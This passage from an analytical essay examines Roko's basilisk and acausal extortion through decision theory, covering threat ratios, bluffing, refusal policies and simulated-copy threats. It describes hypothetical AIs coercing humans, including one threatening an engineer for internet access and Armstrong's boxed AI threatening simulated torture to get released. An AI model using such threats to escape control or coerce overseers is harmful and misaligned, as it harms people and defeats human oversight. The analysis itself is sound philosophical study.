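| Bob keeps his money and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice and Bob both do better if Bob pays than if Alice carries out her threat. In that sense, Bob's $1,000 buys him something, and Baumann accepts in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, which is what the threatener would do with no chance of gaining compliance. If Bob had no way of sending the money, Alice would have no reason to spend $500 on ruining him, so at the baseline both keep their $10,000. Trade leaves both parties above the baseline, while extortion threatens to push the target below it unless the target hands something over. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative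 that the other party did.

A threat alone is not extortion. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that people who haggle threaten each other all the time by hinting that they will walk away. A carpet seller whose customer leaves is no worse off than before the haggling began, whereas Bob loses everything if Alice presses.

People can easily disagree about the baseline. Baumann considers laws that punish anyone who fails to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion if a pure egoist would walk past by default, yet the average person is better off living under it. One could equally call it a trade. He suspects that people condemn extortion mainly for practical reasons, because most would be better off if nobody could do it.

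An AI's baseline depends on what it wants. Baumann imagines an AI that orders an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him after taking over if he refuses. Baumann has to add in a footnote that the AI would otherwise have let the engineer live, because if it was going to kill everyone anyway, "help me and I'll spare you" would be an offer of trade. An AI that enjoyed cruelty would not be an extortionist either, since it would torment people even if it gained nothing from them. A basilisk scenario needs an AI that would leave people alone if it had nothing to gain.

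Once Roko's benevolent AI exists, punishing people for failing to create it can't deter anyone else from that failure. The AI might compare the punishment to a law requiring bystanders to help in an emergency, since it wants to prevent 150,000 deaths a day, but fining one bystander may deter the next.

### When does a threat work?

Baumann proposes three ratios as rules of thumb for judging whether a threat is workable. He thinks all three have to favour the threatener.

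| Ratio | What it compares | Alice and Bob | Workable only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Alice's gain if Bob pays ÷ her loss if she presses | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | above 1 |
| r₂ | Bob's loss if he pays ÷ his further loss if she presses | 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11 | below 1 |
| t | Bob's loss ÷ Alice's loss if she presses | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | above 1 |

If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would fall to 0.2 and she would risk a lot to gain little. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse, because paying would be nearly as bad as the punishment. Bob can also change the ratios. Suppose he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500, so r₁ would drop to 0.4 and t to 4.4. Baumann sees mutual deterrence in the Cold War as a real case of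 this. Neither side could sensibly demand money by threatening a nuclear strike, because it had too much to lose itself.

The third ratio is shakier than the others because it compares one party's loss with the other's. That is easy when both losses are in dollars, but much harder when one party is a human and the other a machine with unfamiliar goals. The ratio may also be redundant in simple cases. When the demand is just a transfer of money, a threat that meets the first two conditions always meets the third, because the demand exceeds the cost of the threat and the harm is more than twice the demand.

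In a basilisk scenario, both of Baumann's ratios favor the threat. The AI stands to gain an earlier or likelier existence and risks only some computing power, so r₁ is high. The target would lose her savings by complying but suffer horribly if the AI punished her, so r₂ is close to zero. The ratios measure what each side has at stake, not whether anyone should believe the threat. Baumann lists credibility among the questions his framework has yet to answer.

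### After the refusal

Suppose Bob refuses. If Alice presses the button, she will have $9,500 instead of $10,000, and she still won't get the $1,000. If Bob can foresee that she therefore won't press it, he has no reason to pay, and if Alice can foresee his refusal, she has no reason to threaten him.

Extortion nevertheless works often enough for countries to need laws against it. One reason is that punishing one victim can frighten others. A gang that burns down one shop loses that shop's payments but scares the other shopkeepers on the street. Another reason is anger. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models how a message can change what people expect, and therefore how angry they become when they don't get it. In the model, a threat can thus commit its sender to a punishment that would otherwise not be worth carrying out. An experiment in which only some pairs had one-way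 communication supported the model. Threateners can also bind themselves in advance, or carry out part of the threat to show that they mean it.

These seem unlikely to help the AI in a basilisk scenario. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that the superpowers of the Cold War had little need to prove their threats credible to outsiders, because no other country had comparable power. A single superintelligence in control of the future would have even less of an audience, and none among the people whose help it needed before it existed. It would have no human temper unless somebody gave it one. Before it existed, it could not bind itself or show the target a sample of the punishment. Baumann makes a similar point about threats that can be carried out only long after the conflict is over. He says that his imaginary AI, after taking over, "would no longer have a reason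 to torture Bob".

The timing problem seems to give a causal decision theorist a decisive reason not to punish, since punishing uses up resources and cannot cause anyone to have helped earlier. Baumann compares the situation to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver who is good at reading faces will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects her to pay him when they reach town. Paying gains her nothing once they arrive, so a causal decision theorist would not pay. The driver can see this in her face and leaves her in the desert. Such an agent cannot credibly make promises or threats that it will later have no reason to carry out.

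A causal agent might notice this weakness and rewrite itself to keep its threats. The LessWrong user Tailcalled accepted that many kinds of AI might do this, whatever their goals, but argued that the incentive extends only to deals that begin after the rewrite. An AI switched on in 2040 could gain by making its threats credible to people making decisions in 2041 but, on causal reasoning, not to people who made theirs in 2026.

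In the April 2026 LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the user Horosphere disagrees. In Newcomb's problem, the same decision process determines both the choice and the earlier prediction of it. Horosphere argues that AIs that want to exist in as many possible worlds as they can might benefit in the same way from being the kind that punishes. This fairly describes how an AI that already followed logical decision theory would reason, but it gives an AI that follows causal decision theory no reason to adopt logical decision theory.

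If the AI does follow logical decision theory, the timing problem is no longer decisive, because the AI treats its choice as also settling what an accurate predictor expected of it. If Bob can read Alice's intentions perfectly and pays only people who really would press the button, then being such a person earns Alice $1,000, and she never has to press it because Bob pays. An AI that declined to punish because the past is over would be like the person in Newcomb's problem who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most of the arguments against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also count against the obvious objection to the basilisk.

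### Punish or bluff?

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a further objection from Yudkowsky. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best when the other player expects cooperation, cooperates, and is then betrayed. The AI's equivalent of betrayal is not carrying out the punishment. It gains most if people help it because they believe it will punish refusers, without spending resources on punishment.

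A simple model makes the comparison easier to follow. It is only an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. Let V be what one target's compliance is worth to the AI, and C the cost of punishing one target who refuses. Under a real policy, the AI punishes every refuser and each target complies with probability p_R. Under a bluff, the AI punishes nobody and each target complies with probability p_B. The real policy is worth p_R × V − (1 − p_R) × C per target, and the bluff is worth p_B × V. Punishing is therefore better only if

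(p_R − p_B)V > (1 − p_R)C.

The left side is the extra compliance the AI gains by intending to carry out its threat, and the right side is the expected cost of punishing those who refuse. The table below sets C to 1, so V is measured in multiples of the cost of one punishment.

| What the target can tell | p_R | p_B | V | Extra compliance | Cost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by reading the AI's code | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | punish |
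| Something | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.7 | punish |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 | bluff |
| Nothing, with far more at stake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10¹² | 0 | 0.9 | bluff |

A target who can read the AI's code complies if the threat is real and refuses if it is a bluff, so the AI has good reason to make the threat real. This case makes acausal blackmail look possible. But a target who cannot tell a real threat from a bluff is equally likely to comply with either. Then p_R = p_B and the left side is zero, so punishing her would do nothing to gain her compliance, however much the AI values it.

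Fear of the basilisk does not change this. Horosphere takes the number of people who are still disturbed by the idea, despite all the arguments against it, as a sign that the threat would work. Horosphere also says in a comment that they would not contribute to AI alignment even if they could, because of the basilisk. But Horosphere cannot check whether any AI will really punish anybody. This kind of response suggests that p_B is above zero for some people, so the AI could get some of what it wants without punishing anyone, but it is not evidence that p_R is any higher.

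### Could a slight gain be enough?

A reader objected in a comment on Raemon's post that p_R and p_B need not be exactly equal. If torture raised the chance of cooperation even slightly, it might be worthwhile for an AI whose existence was at stake. Suppose that p_B is 0.1 and p_R is higher by one in a billion. With V at 1,000, the extra compliance is worth 0.000001, far less than the 0.9 the AI loses by punishing. With V at 10¹², the extra compliance is worth 1,000, and the AI should punish. So the inequality does not rule out punishment by itself, because a large enough V can justify it for almost any positive difference between p_R and p_B.

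Horosphere tries to weaken the objection by reducing the AI's expected loss from punishing. The AI could arrange to punish only in universes that have some rare, randomly distributed property. If it punished in one universe out of a thousand, the expected loss in the example would fall from 0.9 to 0.0009. A smaller positive difference would then be enough to justify punishing, but the difference would also shrink, because a target who struggles to distinguish an AI that always punishes from one that never does will find it even harder to recognise one that punishes a thousandth of the time. If she can't tell at all, the AI gains nothing by punishing, so even a loss of 0.0009 isn't justified.

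The bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the difference is positive. People who became convinced that a particular AI would torture them might help to build it, or they might do everything they could to stop it. Roko himself drew the second conclusion. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said that if he expected a design to behave like this, he would build a different one. If p_R counts helpers minus opponents, a sincere policy could easily lower it. Because V is so large, it magnifies a loss as much as a gain. With V at 10¹², a difference of minus one in a billion makes punishing worth −1,000, even before subtracting the resources it uses. An AI that thought the two directions equally likely would expect no gain in compliance and would still have to use resources on the punishment.

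The target has to know the direction herself, because her behaviour is supposed to depend on it. It is therefore not enough for a superintelligence to know the direction, as it perhaps would even if we do not, unless the target also knows what it found.

The model also limits how severe the punishment can be. In the example with a gain of 1,000, the AI should punish only if punishing one refuser costs less than about 1,100. If a cost of 1 buys a century of torment, the limit is roughly 110,000 years, which is horrifying but finite. Baumann similarly notes that a threatener would not necessarily choose the largest possible threat, because a larger one costs more to carry out. Unlike the victim of Pascal's mugging, the target of a basilisk therefore has at least some reason to find larger threats less credible, since a longer punishment is less worthwhile for the AI. A story with a richer AI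 and grander goals can make V grow along with the punishment, but a larger V gives the AI no reason to punish if p_R and p_B are equal.

### What would the target have to know?

The threat is worth carrying out only if the target's choice depends on whether the AI would really punish her. For that, she would need to know how the AI makes decisions, including whether it cares about influencing predictions that people made before it existed. She would also need some idea of how much her help matters to it, what it would lose by punishing her, and what else might stop it. Most importantly, she would have to be able to distinguish it from an otherwise identical AI that bluffs. The AI would have to know that she could do this, or it would have no reason to be sincere. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they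 were trying to. He also asked why anyone would try, since success would only give the AI a motive to hurt them.

Raemon says that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI by simulating it would take an enormous brain, and that "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." This may overstate the computation needed. He also cites Andrew Critch, who argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements through short proofs about each other, because simulations take so much computation. A proof about an AI's behaviour could in principle be short enough for a person to follow, but it would need premises, such as the AI's code or an exact specification of its goals, and nobody has those for a machine that does not yet exist.

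Horosphere thinks a simple model of a superintelligence is enough for a person to predict whether it would torture them. On this view, most of its mind has no bearing on that decision, so the person can ignore nearly everything except the argument for punishing, which a human can understand perfectly well. This is partly right, since a person can predict what a calculator will show for 6288 + 1048 without knowing anything about its circuits.

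She can do that because she knows the calculator is adding those two numbers, but she doesn't know what calculation the AI would perform. Horosphere's post discusses several things that might change the AI's decision, including attacks by friendlier superintelligences and norms among advanced minds against exploiting others, and reaches no firm conclusion about any of them. It also defines the basilisk as an AI that "countervailing reasons" do not prevent from punishing. The simple argument does predict what such an AI will do, but only because the definition excludes every AI that would decide otherwise. The definition doesn't make it any clearer how likely anyone is to build an AI that fits it.

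The post also considers whether the AI might work through the argument for punishment in an isolated part of its mind, a "sandbox", and then ignore the result. Horosphere replies that a human who realised this would no longer be afraid, so the trick would fail. But a human who only suspects the trick cannot check. Her suspicion applies equally to an AI that bluffs and one that does not, so it lowers both p_R and p_B and leaves no difference between them.

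A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposed a better test, which was to write out a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed and then check each step. Horosphere declined, partly because no single possible world would settle the matter and partly for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled". That is understandable in someone who is frightened, but it leaves the argument too vague to distinguish a real threat from a bluff. The test would be more informative for two programs that could read each other's code, a case that worried a commenter on Raemon's post. He agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably does not work, but pointed out that the reasons might not apply when both sides are AIs.

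## Does a policy of refusing protect the target?

If two AIs could read each other's code, one might know that the other's threat was real, and so could not dismiss it as a probable bluff. Many people who write about acausal blackmail recommend that the target adopt a *refusal policy*, a settled disposition never to give in to threats, so that threats are not worth making.

### Two kinds of blackmail

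Yudkowsky and Soares examine refusal with a case they call *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. Because publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The program sends the target a letter explaining the situation. The threat cannot be a bluff, because nobody has to decide later whether to carry it out.

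A causal decision theorist, whom the paper names Carl, opens the letter and compares what each act would now cause. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this. Carl would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse before the letter arrived, but now it is too late. An evidential decision theorist also pays.

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, asks what would happen if her decision procedure told her to pay on receiving such a letter, and what would happen if it told her to refuse. If it told her to pay, the blackmailer's model of her would give the same answer, so the blackmailer would run the program and Fiona would lose $1,000. If it told her to refuse, the blackmailer would foresee that too and wouldn't run the program, so she would lose nothing. She therefore refuses, and would do so even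 with the letter in her hand, though a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her one.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has stolen its source code can deploy a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Like Carl's blackmailer, the researcher acts only when confident of payment. If the AI follows causal decision theory and knows that the researcher is about to steal its code, it will commit itself to refusing, because the commitment will cause the researcher to see from the code that it will refuse.

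In *retro blackmail*, the AI can rewrite itself only after the researcher has obtained its original code. The researcher uses that code to predict whether the AI will do so. A causal reasoner sees no point in the rewrite, because it can't change the copy the researcher is studying. If the researcher predicts payment from that copy, they will release the virus anyway, and an AI that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an AI certain the virus was coming would pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it. Tailcalled's point, that a causal agent's rewrite helps it only in later dealings, therefore applies to targets as well as threateners.

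Soares and Fallenstein think a target needs two things to escape retro blackmail. The first is *policy selection*, which means choosing a whole plan for how to respond to each possible observation, instead of the best act given what one has already observed. This would be enough if the researcher predicted from the AI's current code, because "never pay" is the better plan. But the researcher predicts from the original code, so the AI also needs *logical counterfactuals*, a way to work out what else would be different if a decision procedure gave a different output. With these, the AI can reason that its original code and its present self will reach the same conclusion about the rewrite, so the researcher will foresee the rewrite and leave the virus alone. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals.

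Evidential reasoners have a weakness of their own that someone can exploit without making a threat. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at one of its companies, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Once the AI receives the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays, although paying does not prevent one. An AI that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

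### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Real blackmailers are not perfect predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares consider one who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A policy of paying still costs $1,000, because every payer gets a letter, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Fiona therefore refuses even when she knows that her letter was sent by mistake, and she loses the million. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 per cent. This looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011 per cent, but $1,100 at 0.11 per cent.

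In that example the blackmailer is never wrong about payers. Suppose instead that she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and call her accuracy r. Let a be the cost of paying and b the cost of the executed threat. A payer gets a letter with probability r and loses ra on average. A refuser gets one only when the blackmailer is wrong, and loses (1 − r)b on average. Refusing is therefore better if (1 − r)b is less than ra, or equivalently if

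r > b/(a + b).

| Threat | Cost of paying (a) | Cost if carried out (b) | Refuse if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock-market virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | about 99.9% |
| The same demand with a larger threat | $1,000 | $1 billion | about 99.9999% |
| A day's work, or 10¹⁸ days of agony | 1 day | 10¹⁸ days | 100%, less about one part in 10¹⁸ |

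Refusing the virus researcher is easy to justify because the demand is two thirds of the damage, but in basilisk scenarios the demand is tiny compared with the punishment. In the last row, refusing is the better policy only if the AI makes fewer than one error in 10¹⁸ when it predicts human choices. If it is any less accurate, functional decision theory recommends complying, at least to someone who maximises expected value and is sure that the AI exists and will punish refusers whom it misjudges. A large enough threat has the same result for any accuracy short of perfection, which is the problem of fanaticism again, with the blackmailer's error rate as the small probability.

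How often a blackmailer makes mistakes also depends on how much she loses from them. In mechanical blackmail she stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of being paid. A superintelligence that loses almost nothing by punishing would have little reason to be careful. If one person's compliance were worth 1,000 times what the AI lost by carrying out one punishment, and the AI could not bluff, it would profit from threatening anyone with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of giving in. A refusal policy therefore protects better against threateners who have a lot to lose.

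A basilisk acts after the target has refused, so it already knows what she did. It must instead judge whether a real threat would have made her comply, and it may have only old records as evidence. If it concludes that no threat would have worked, it has no reason to punish her.

The formula counts only one payment, but someone known to pay can expect more demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages other people to make threats. Suppose a reputation for paying attracts a hundred blackmailers for every one who would consider targeting a known refuser. The accuracy needed to justify refusing in mechanical blackmail then falls from 99.9 per cent to about 91 per cent. The blackmailers could also demand more than $1,000, since Carl would pay anything short of the full million. If they demand $999,000,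 refusing is the better policy against anyone who predicts slightly better than a coin toss.

Extra demands cannot justify refusing threats of every size, because a target can pay no more than she has, while the threatened harm can grow without limit. But paying may not keep her safe either. Baumann imagines a "threat auction" in which several extortionists threaten the same person, each trying to outbid the others. She cannot satisfy them all, so some may carry out their threats even though she is willing to pay. He doubts that such auctions would work well, partly because they make refusing more attractive. If payers sometimes suffer the threatened harm too, b counts against both policies. When b is vast, the size of the payment hardly matters, and the better policy is whichever makes the harm less likely. Nobody has evidence about which policy would do that for a superintelligence that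 does not exist yet.

### Is it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks refusing at that point is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor. The victim is certain she will never face a similar choice again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay, and that it is no use telling her refusers rarely get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

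The example requires a more accurate blackmailer than it may seem to. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory also recommends paying the dollar if the blackmailer is wrong more than about once in a million cases. If the blackmailer is more accurate than that, Schwarz's objection applies in full, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion he finds insane. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

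Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who follow functional decision theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do much better, but over a whole life, people known to refuse may do better because blackmailers leave them alone. A commenter objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who follows the theory, so the case in which she does worse is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average across a population, but did not think this showed that their choices were rational.

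William MacAskill gives a harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to take the right one. If she had expected the person to take the left box, she would have left both empty. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box even though the bomb is in it, because people whose reasoning leads them to the left box almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who knows exactly what each act will bring about should choose the act with the best result.

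The choice has the same structure as a blackmail letter sent by mistake, with $100 as the payment and a horrible death as the threat carried out. The theory recommends the left box only if the death is less bad than losing about $10²⁶. Someone who thought the death worse than losing any sum of money would take the right box on either theory. That limits the example, but the recommendation is still very strange for anyone who puts a price on her life.

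Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, defended the recommendation in the comments. He argued that a policy should be judged by the probabilities that held before the person looked into the boxes. The description of the case implies that things could have turned out differently, and taking the left box is best on those earlier probabilities. This argument explains how the theory reaches its answer, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who can see the bomb.

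MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. He thinks paying can be the right act once the letter has arrived, even though the right disposition is to refuse. Schwarz suggests making people care about something besides money. If a man is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit, refusing is rational for him even on causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. So a refusal policy does not require functional decision theory. But his pride has to outweigh the threatened harm, which is believable if the threat is to reveal an embarrassing secret but not if it is 10¹⁸ days of agony.

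*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also raises a problem about how blackmailers choose their victims, because someone can predict a choice without modelling the chooser's reasoning. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. Functional decision theory would treat this as a mere correlation, as it does in the smoking lesion problem. By the same logic, if a blackmailer chose her victims by age and income, Fiona's reasoning would have no bearing on whether she got a letter, and she would pay just as Carl does. Most people who predict human behaviour work in roughly this way. A future AI judging somebody long dead might have to do the same, in which case functional decision theory would protect that person little more than causal decision theory does.

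### What if the threatener commits first?

A refusal policy works by making the threatener adapt to the target, but the threatener may try to make the target adapt instead. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener could foresee that the target will refuse and make no threat, or the target could foresee that the threatener has verifiably committed to carrying out the threat and give in. Baumann finds both outcomes equally plausible at first sight and sees no obvious solution.

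The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of problem a *commitment race*. Each side wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, because a side that finds the other already committed has to choose between yielding and disaster. This gives both sides a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. If both do, the threatener carries out the threat and neither side gets what it wanted.

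A refuser can also make her commitment more credible by giving herself more to lose by breaking it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has publicly declared that it never gives in to ransom demands from terrorists and would lose credibility if it did. The article also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If an AI can predict a human perfectly but she cannot see into the AI, it can see her commitment to refuse, but she cannot see its commitment to punish. In a basilisk scenario, the target also makes her choice years before the AI exists, so she seems well placed to commit first. An AI that follows an updateless theory might not accept that she committed first, since it tries to act on the policy it would have chosen before learning what she did, but its commitment still would not make her comply if she could not see it.

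Yudkowsky thinks commitment races arise only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He illustrates his alternative with the ultimatum game, in which two people share a sum of money only if they agree on a division. Suppose they have $10, he considers $5 each fair, and the other person demands $6, threatening to leave them both with nothing. He would agree with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so they gain nothing by demanding more than the fair share. He would agree to a demand for $8 slightly less than 5/8 of the time. But when the demand is $6, he expects only about $3.33 himself, and about one time in six they both get nothing.

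Yudkowsky expects the idea to generalise, but he doesn't prove that it does. In cases of pure extortion, it would seem to recommend never giving in. A blackmailer who left the target alone would receive nothing from her, so the blackmailer's fair share is zero, and any chance of the target giving in would make the threat worthwhile. This policy removes the incentive for threateners who consider how the target would respond, but it does not help against one that has already committed to its threat without considering this. When the threat is astronomical, a single threatener of that kind could do enormous harm.

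There is no general proof that agents of this kind can avoid blackmail. According to the Alignment Forum account of the basilisk, nobody had formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail or formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a case in which one gives in, since Fiona pays when the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough. A proof that covered every threat and every fallible predictor would therefore require changing either the theory or how the target values outcomes. The same account suggests that if these theories turned out to be vulnerable, they would probably not be the best theories. That is a reasonable standard for a decision theory, but it isn't evidence that any existing theory meets it.

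### A threat that nobody has made

Carl has a letter, a deadline, a named sum and a program that is already running, and he pays because he knows what will happen if he doesn't. Someone who reads about the basilisk today has only a description of an AI that might exist one day. She would also have to give up her savings whether or not any such AI ever existed, whereas Carl pays nothing unless a letter comes.

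If someone worried about the basilisk follows causal decision theory, she has a reason to comply only if she expects to be punished for refusing. She has no good grounds to expect this, because an AI gains nothing by punishing people who cannot tell its threat from a bluff. Functional decision theory gives her no better reason to comply. MacAskill and Schwarz object to refusing after a credible threat has arrived, and she has received none. She can still frighten herself by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous punishment, and a policy of refusing doesn't show what is wrong with that calculation. But she can ignore a threat nobody has made without first deciding what Fiona should do about a genuine blackmail letter.

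## Does it matter that you might be a simulated copy?

In a common variant of the basilisk argument, the superintelligence runs a vast number of simulated copies of people from its past, each with the memories and surroundings of the original, and tortures the copies that refuse to serve it. Someone reading about the basilisk today would then be unable to tell from her surroundings whether she is the original or a copy, so she could not be sure that she lives before the AI does.

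In Roko's version, a causal decision theorist can reason that the AI would gain nothing by punishing her, because her choice will be long over when it arrives. A simulated copy, however, makes her choice while the AI is already running. If the AI has set up the simulation to torture refusers, her refusal causes the torture in the ordinary way, perhaps a few minutes later. So if the decision theorist thinks she may be a copy, she has a reason to obey. How strong that reason is depends on her *self-locating belief*, her belief about who, where or when she is.

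### Dr. Evil and Dave

The philosophical original of this threat is a comic but serious thought experiment in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The letter says that the Force has made a duplicate of him and put the duplicate in a replica of the battle station. The duplicate's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the letter too. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

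Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates, but that doesn't help him unless he knows he isn't one. He remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, and so does the duplicate. Elga concludes that whoever reads the letter should give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being the duplicate, and should surrender.

The principle behind this, which Elga calls *indifference*, is that predicaments deserve equal credence if they feel exactly the same and belong to the same possible world. He argues for the even split with a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. While a man, Al, sleeps, researchers toss the coin and duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. He would learn nothing about the coin from finding out that he is Al, so his credence in heads would stay at 10 per cent. "Tails and I am Al" is therefore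 nine times as likely for him as "heads and I am Al".

In another version of the case, the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still give heads 10 per cent. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads, although the odds were nine to one against it. So "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely. Since the coin has no bearing on who he is, the two heads possibilities must be equally likely as well.

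Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that the step with only one sleeper waking is circular, because it is justified only for someone who already accepts the indifference principle. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks the principle confuses uncertainty with risk, because having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. He also notes that some philosophers count a person's hands, not just her experience of them, as part of her evidence. On their view, she has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if everything seems the same to both.

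In Weatherson's most striking objection, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of a woman named Morgan, each with a serial number she cannot see. Indifference requires each Morgan to give every number the same probability, which can only be zero. Those probabilities then add up to zero, although she certainly has some number. This is a real difficulty for the principle, but it doesn't arise for a computer with finite resources, which can run only finitely many copies. The objection about uncertainty doesn't help the target much either, because declining to put her chance of being a copy at exactly one half doesn't justify putting it near zero.

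Stuart Armstrong brought the threat into discussions of AI with *The AI in a box boxes you*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2010. In the post, Dave guards an AI that is cut off from the outside world. The AI tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will be tortured only if it refuses to let the AI out. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes this as a reversal in which the AI persuades its keeper that he is almost certainly the simulation.

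### How likely is it that she is a copy?

If Dave knew that the AI had made the copies, Elga's indifference principle would put his chance of being the real Dave at one in several million. But Dave doesn't know this, and neither does someone worrying about the basilisk. Elga restricts his principle to a single possible world because, without the restriction, everyone would have to think they were as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person, which he calls absurd. His principle divides a person's credence among the copies in a world that contains them, but it does not settle how likely that world is.

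Let q be the prior probability that a punishing simulator exists, and N the number of copies it runs of one person. There are two well-known ways to proceed. On the *unweighted rule*, the number of observers does not itself favour a hypothesis, so her credence that the simulator exists stays at q. If it exists, N of the N + 1 people in her situation are copies. Her credence in being a copy is therefore

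qN/(N + 1),

which is never above q.

On the *weighted rule*, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of people it places in her situation. The hypothesis that the simulator exists gets a weight of q(N + 1), and the hypothesis that it doesn't gets 1 − q, because then she is the only one. The copies account for qN of a total weight of qN + 1, so her credence in being a copy is

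qN/(qN + 1).

The table takes q to be one in a billion.

| Copies (N) | Chance of being a copy, unweighted | Chance of being a copy, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 billion | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | about 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | about 1 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The choice of rule can reverse the decision. Suppose there are a trillion copies, obeying takes a day's work, and the punishment is Armstrong's thousand years, or about 365,000 days. If she multiplies the punishment by one in a billion, she expects about 0.0004 days of torture. Even if a day of torture is a hundred times as bad as a day's work, she should refuse. Under the weighted rule, she expects almost the full thousand years and should obey.

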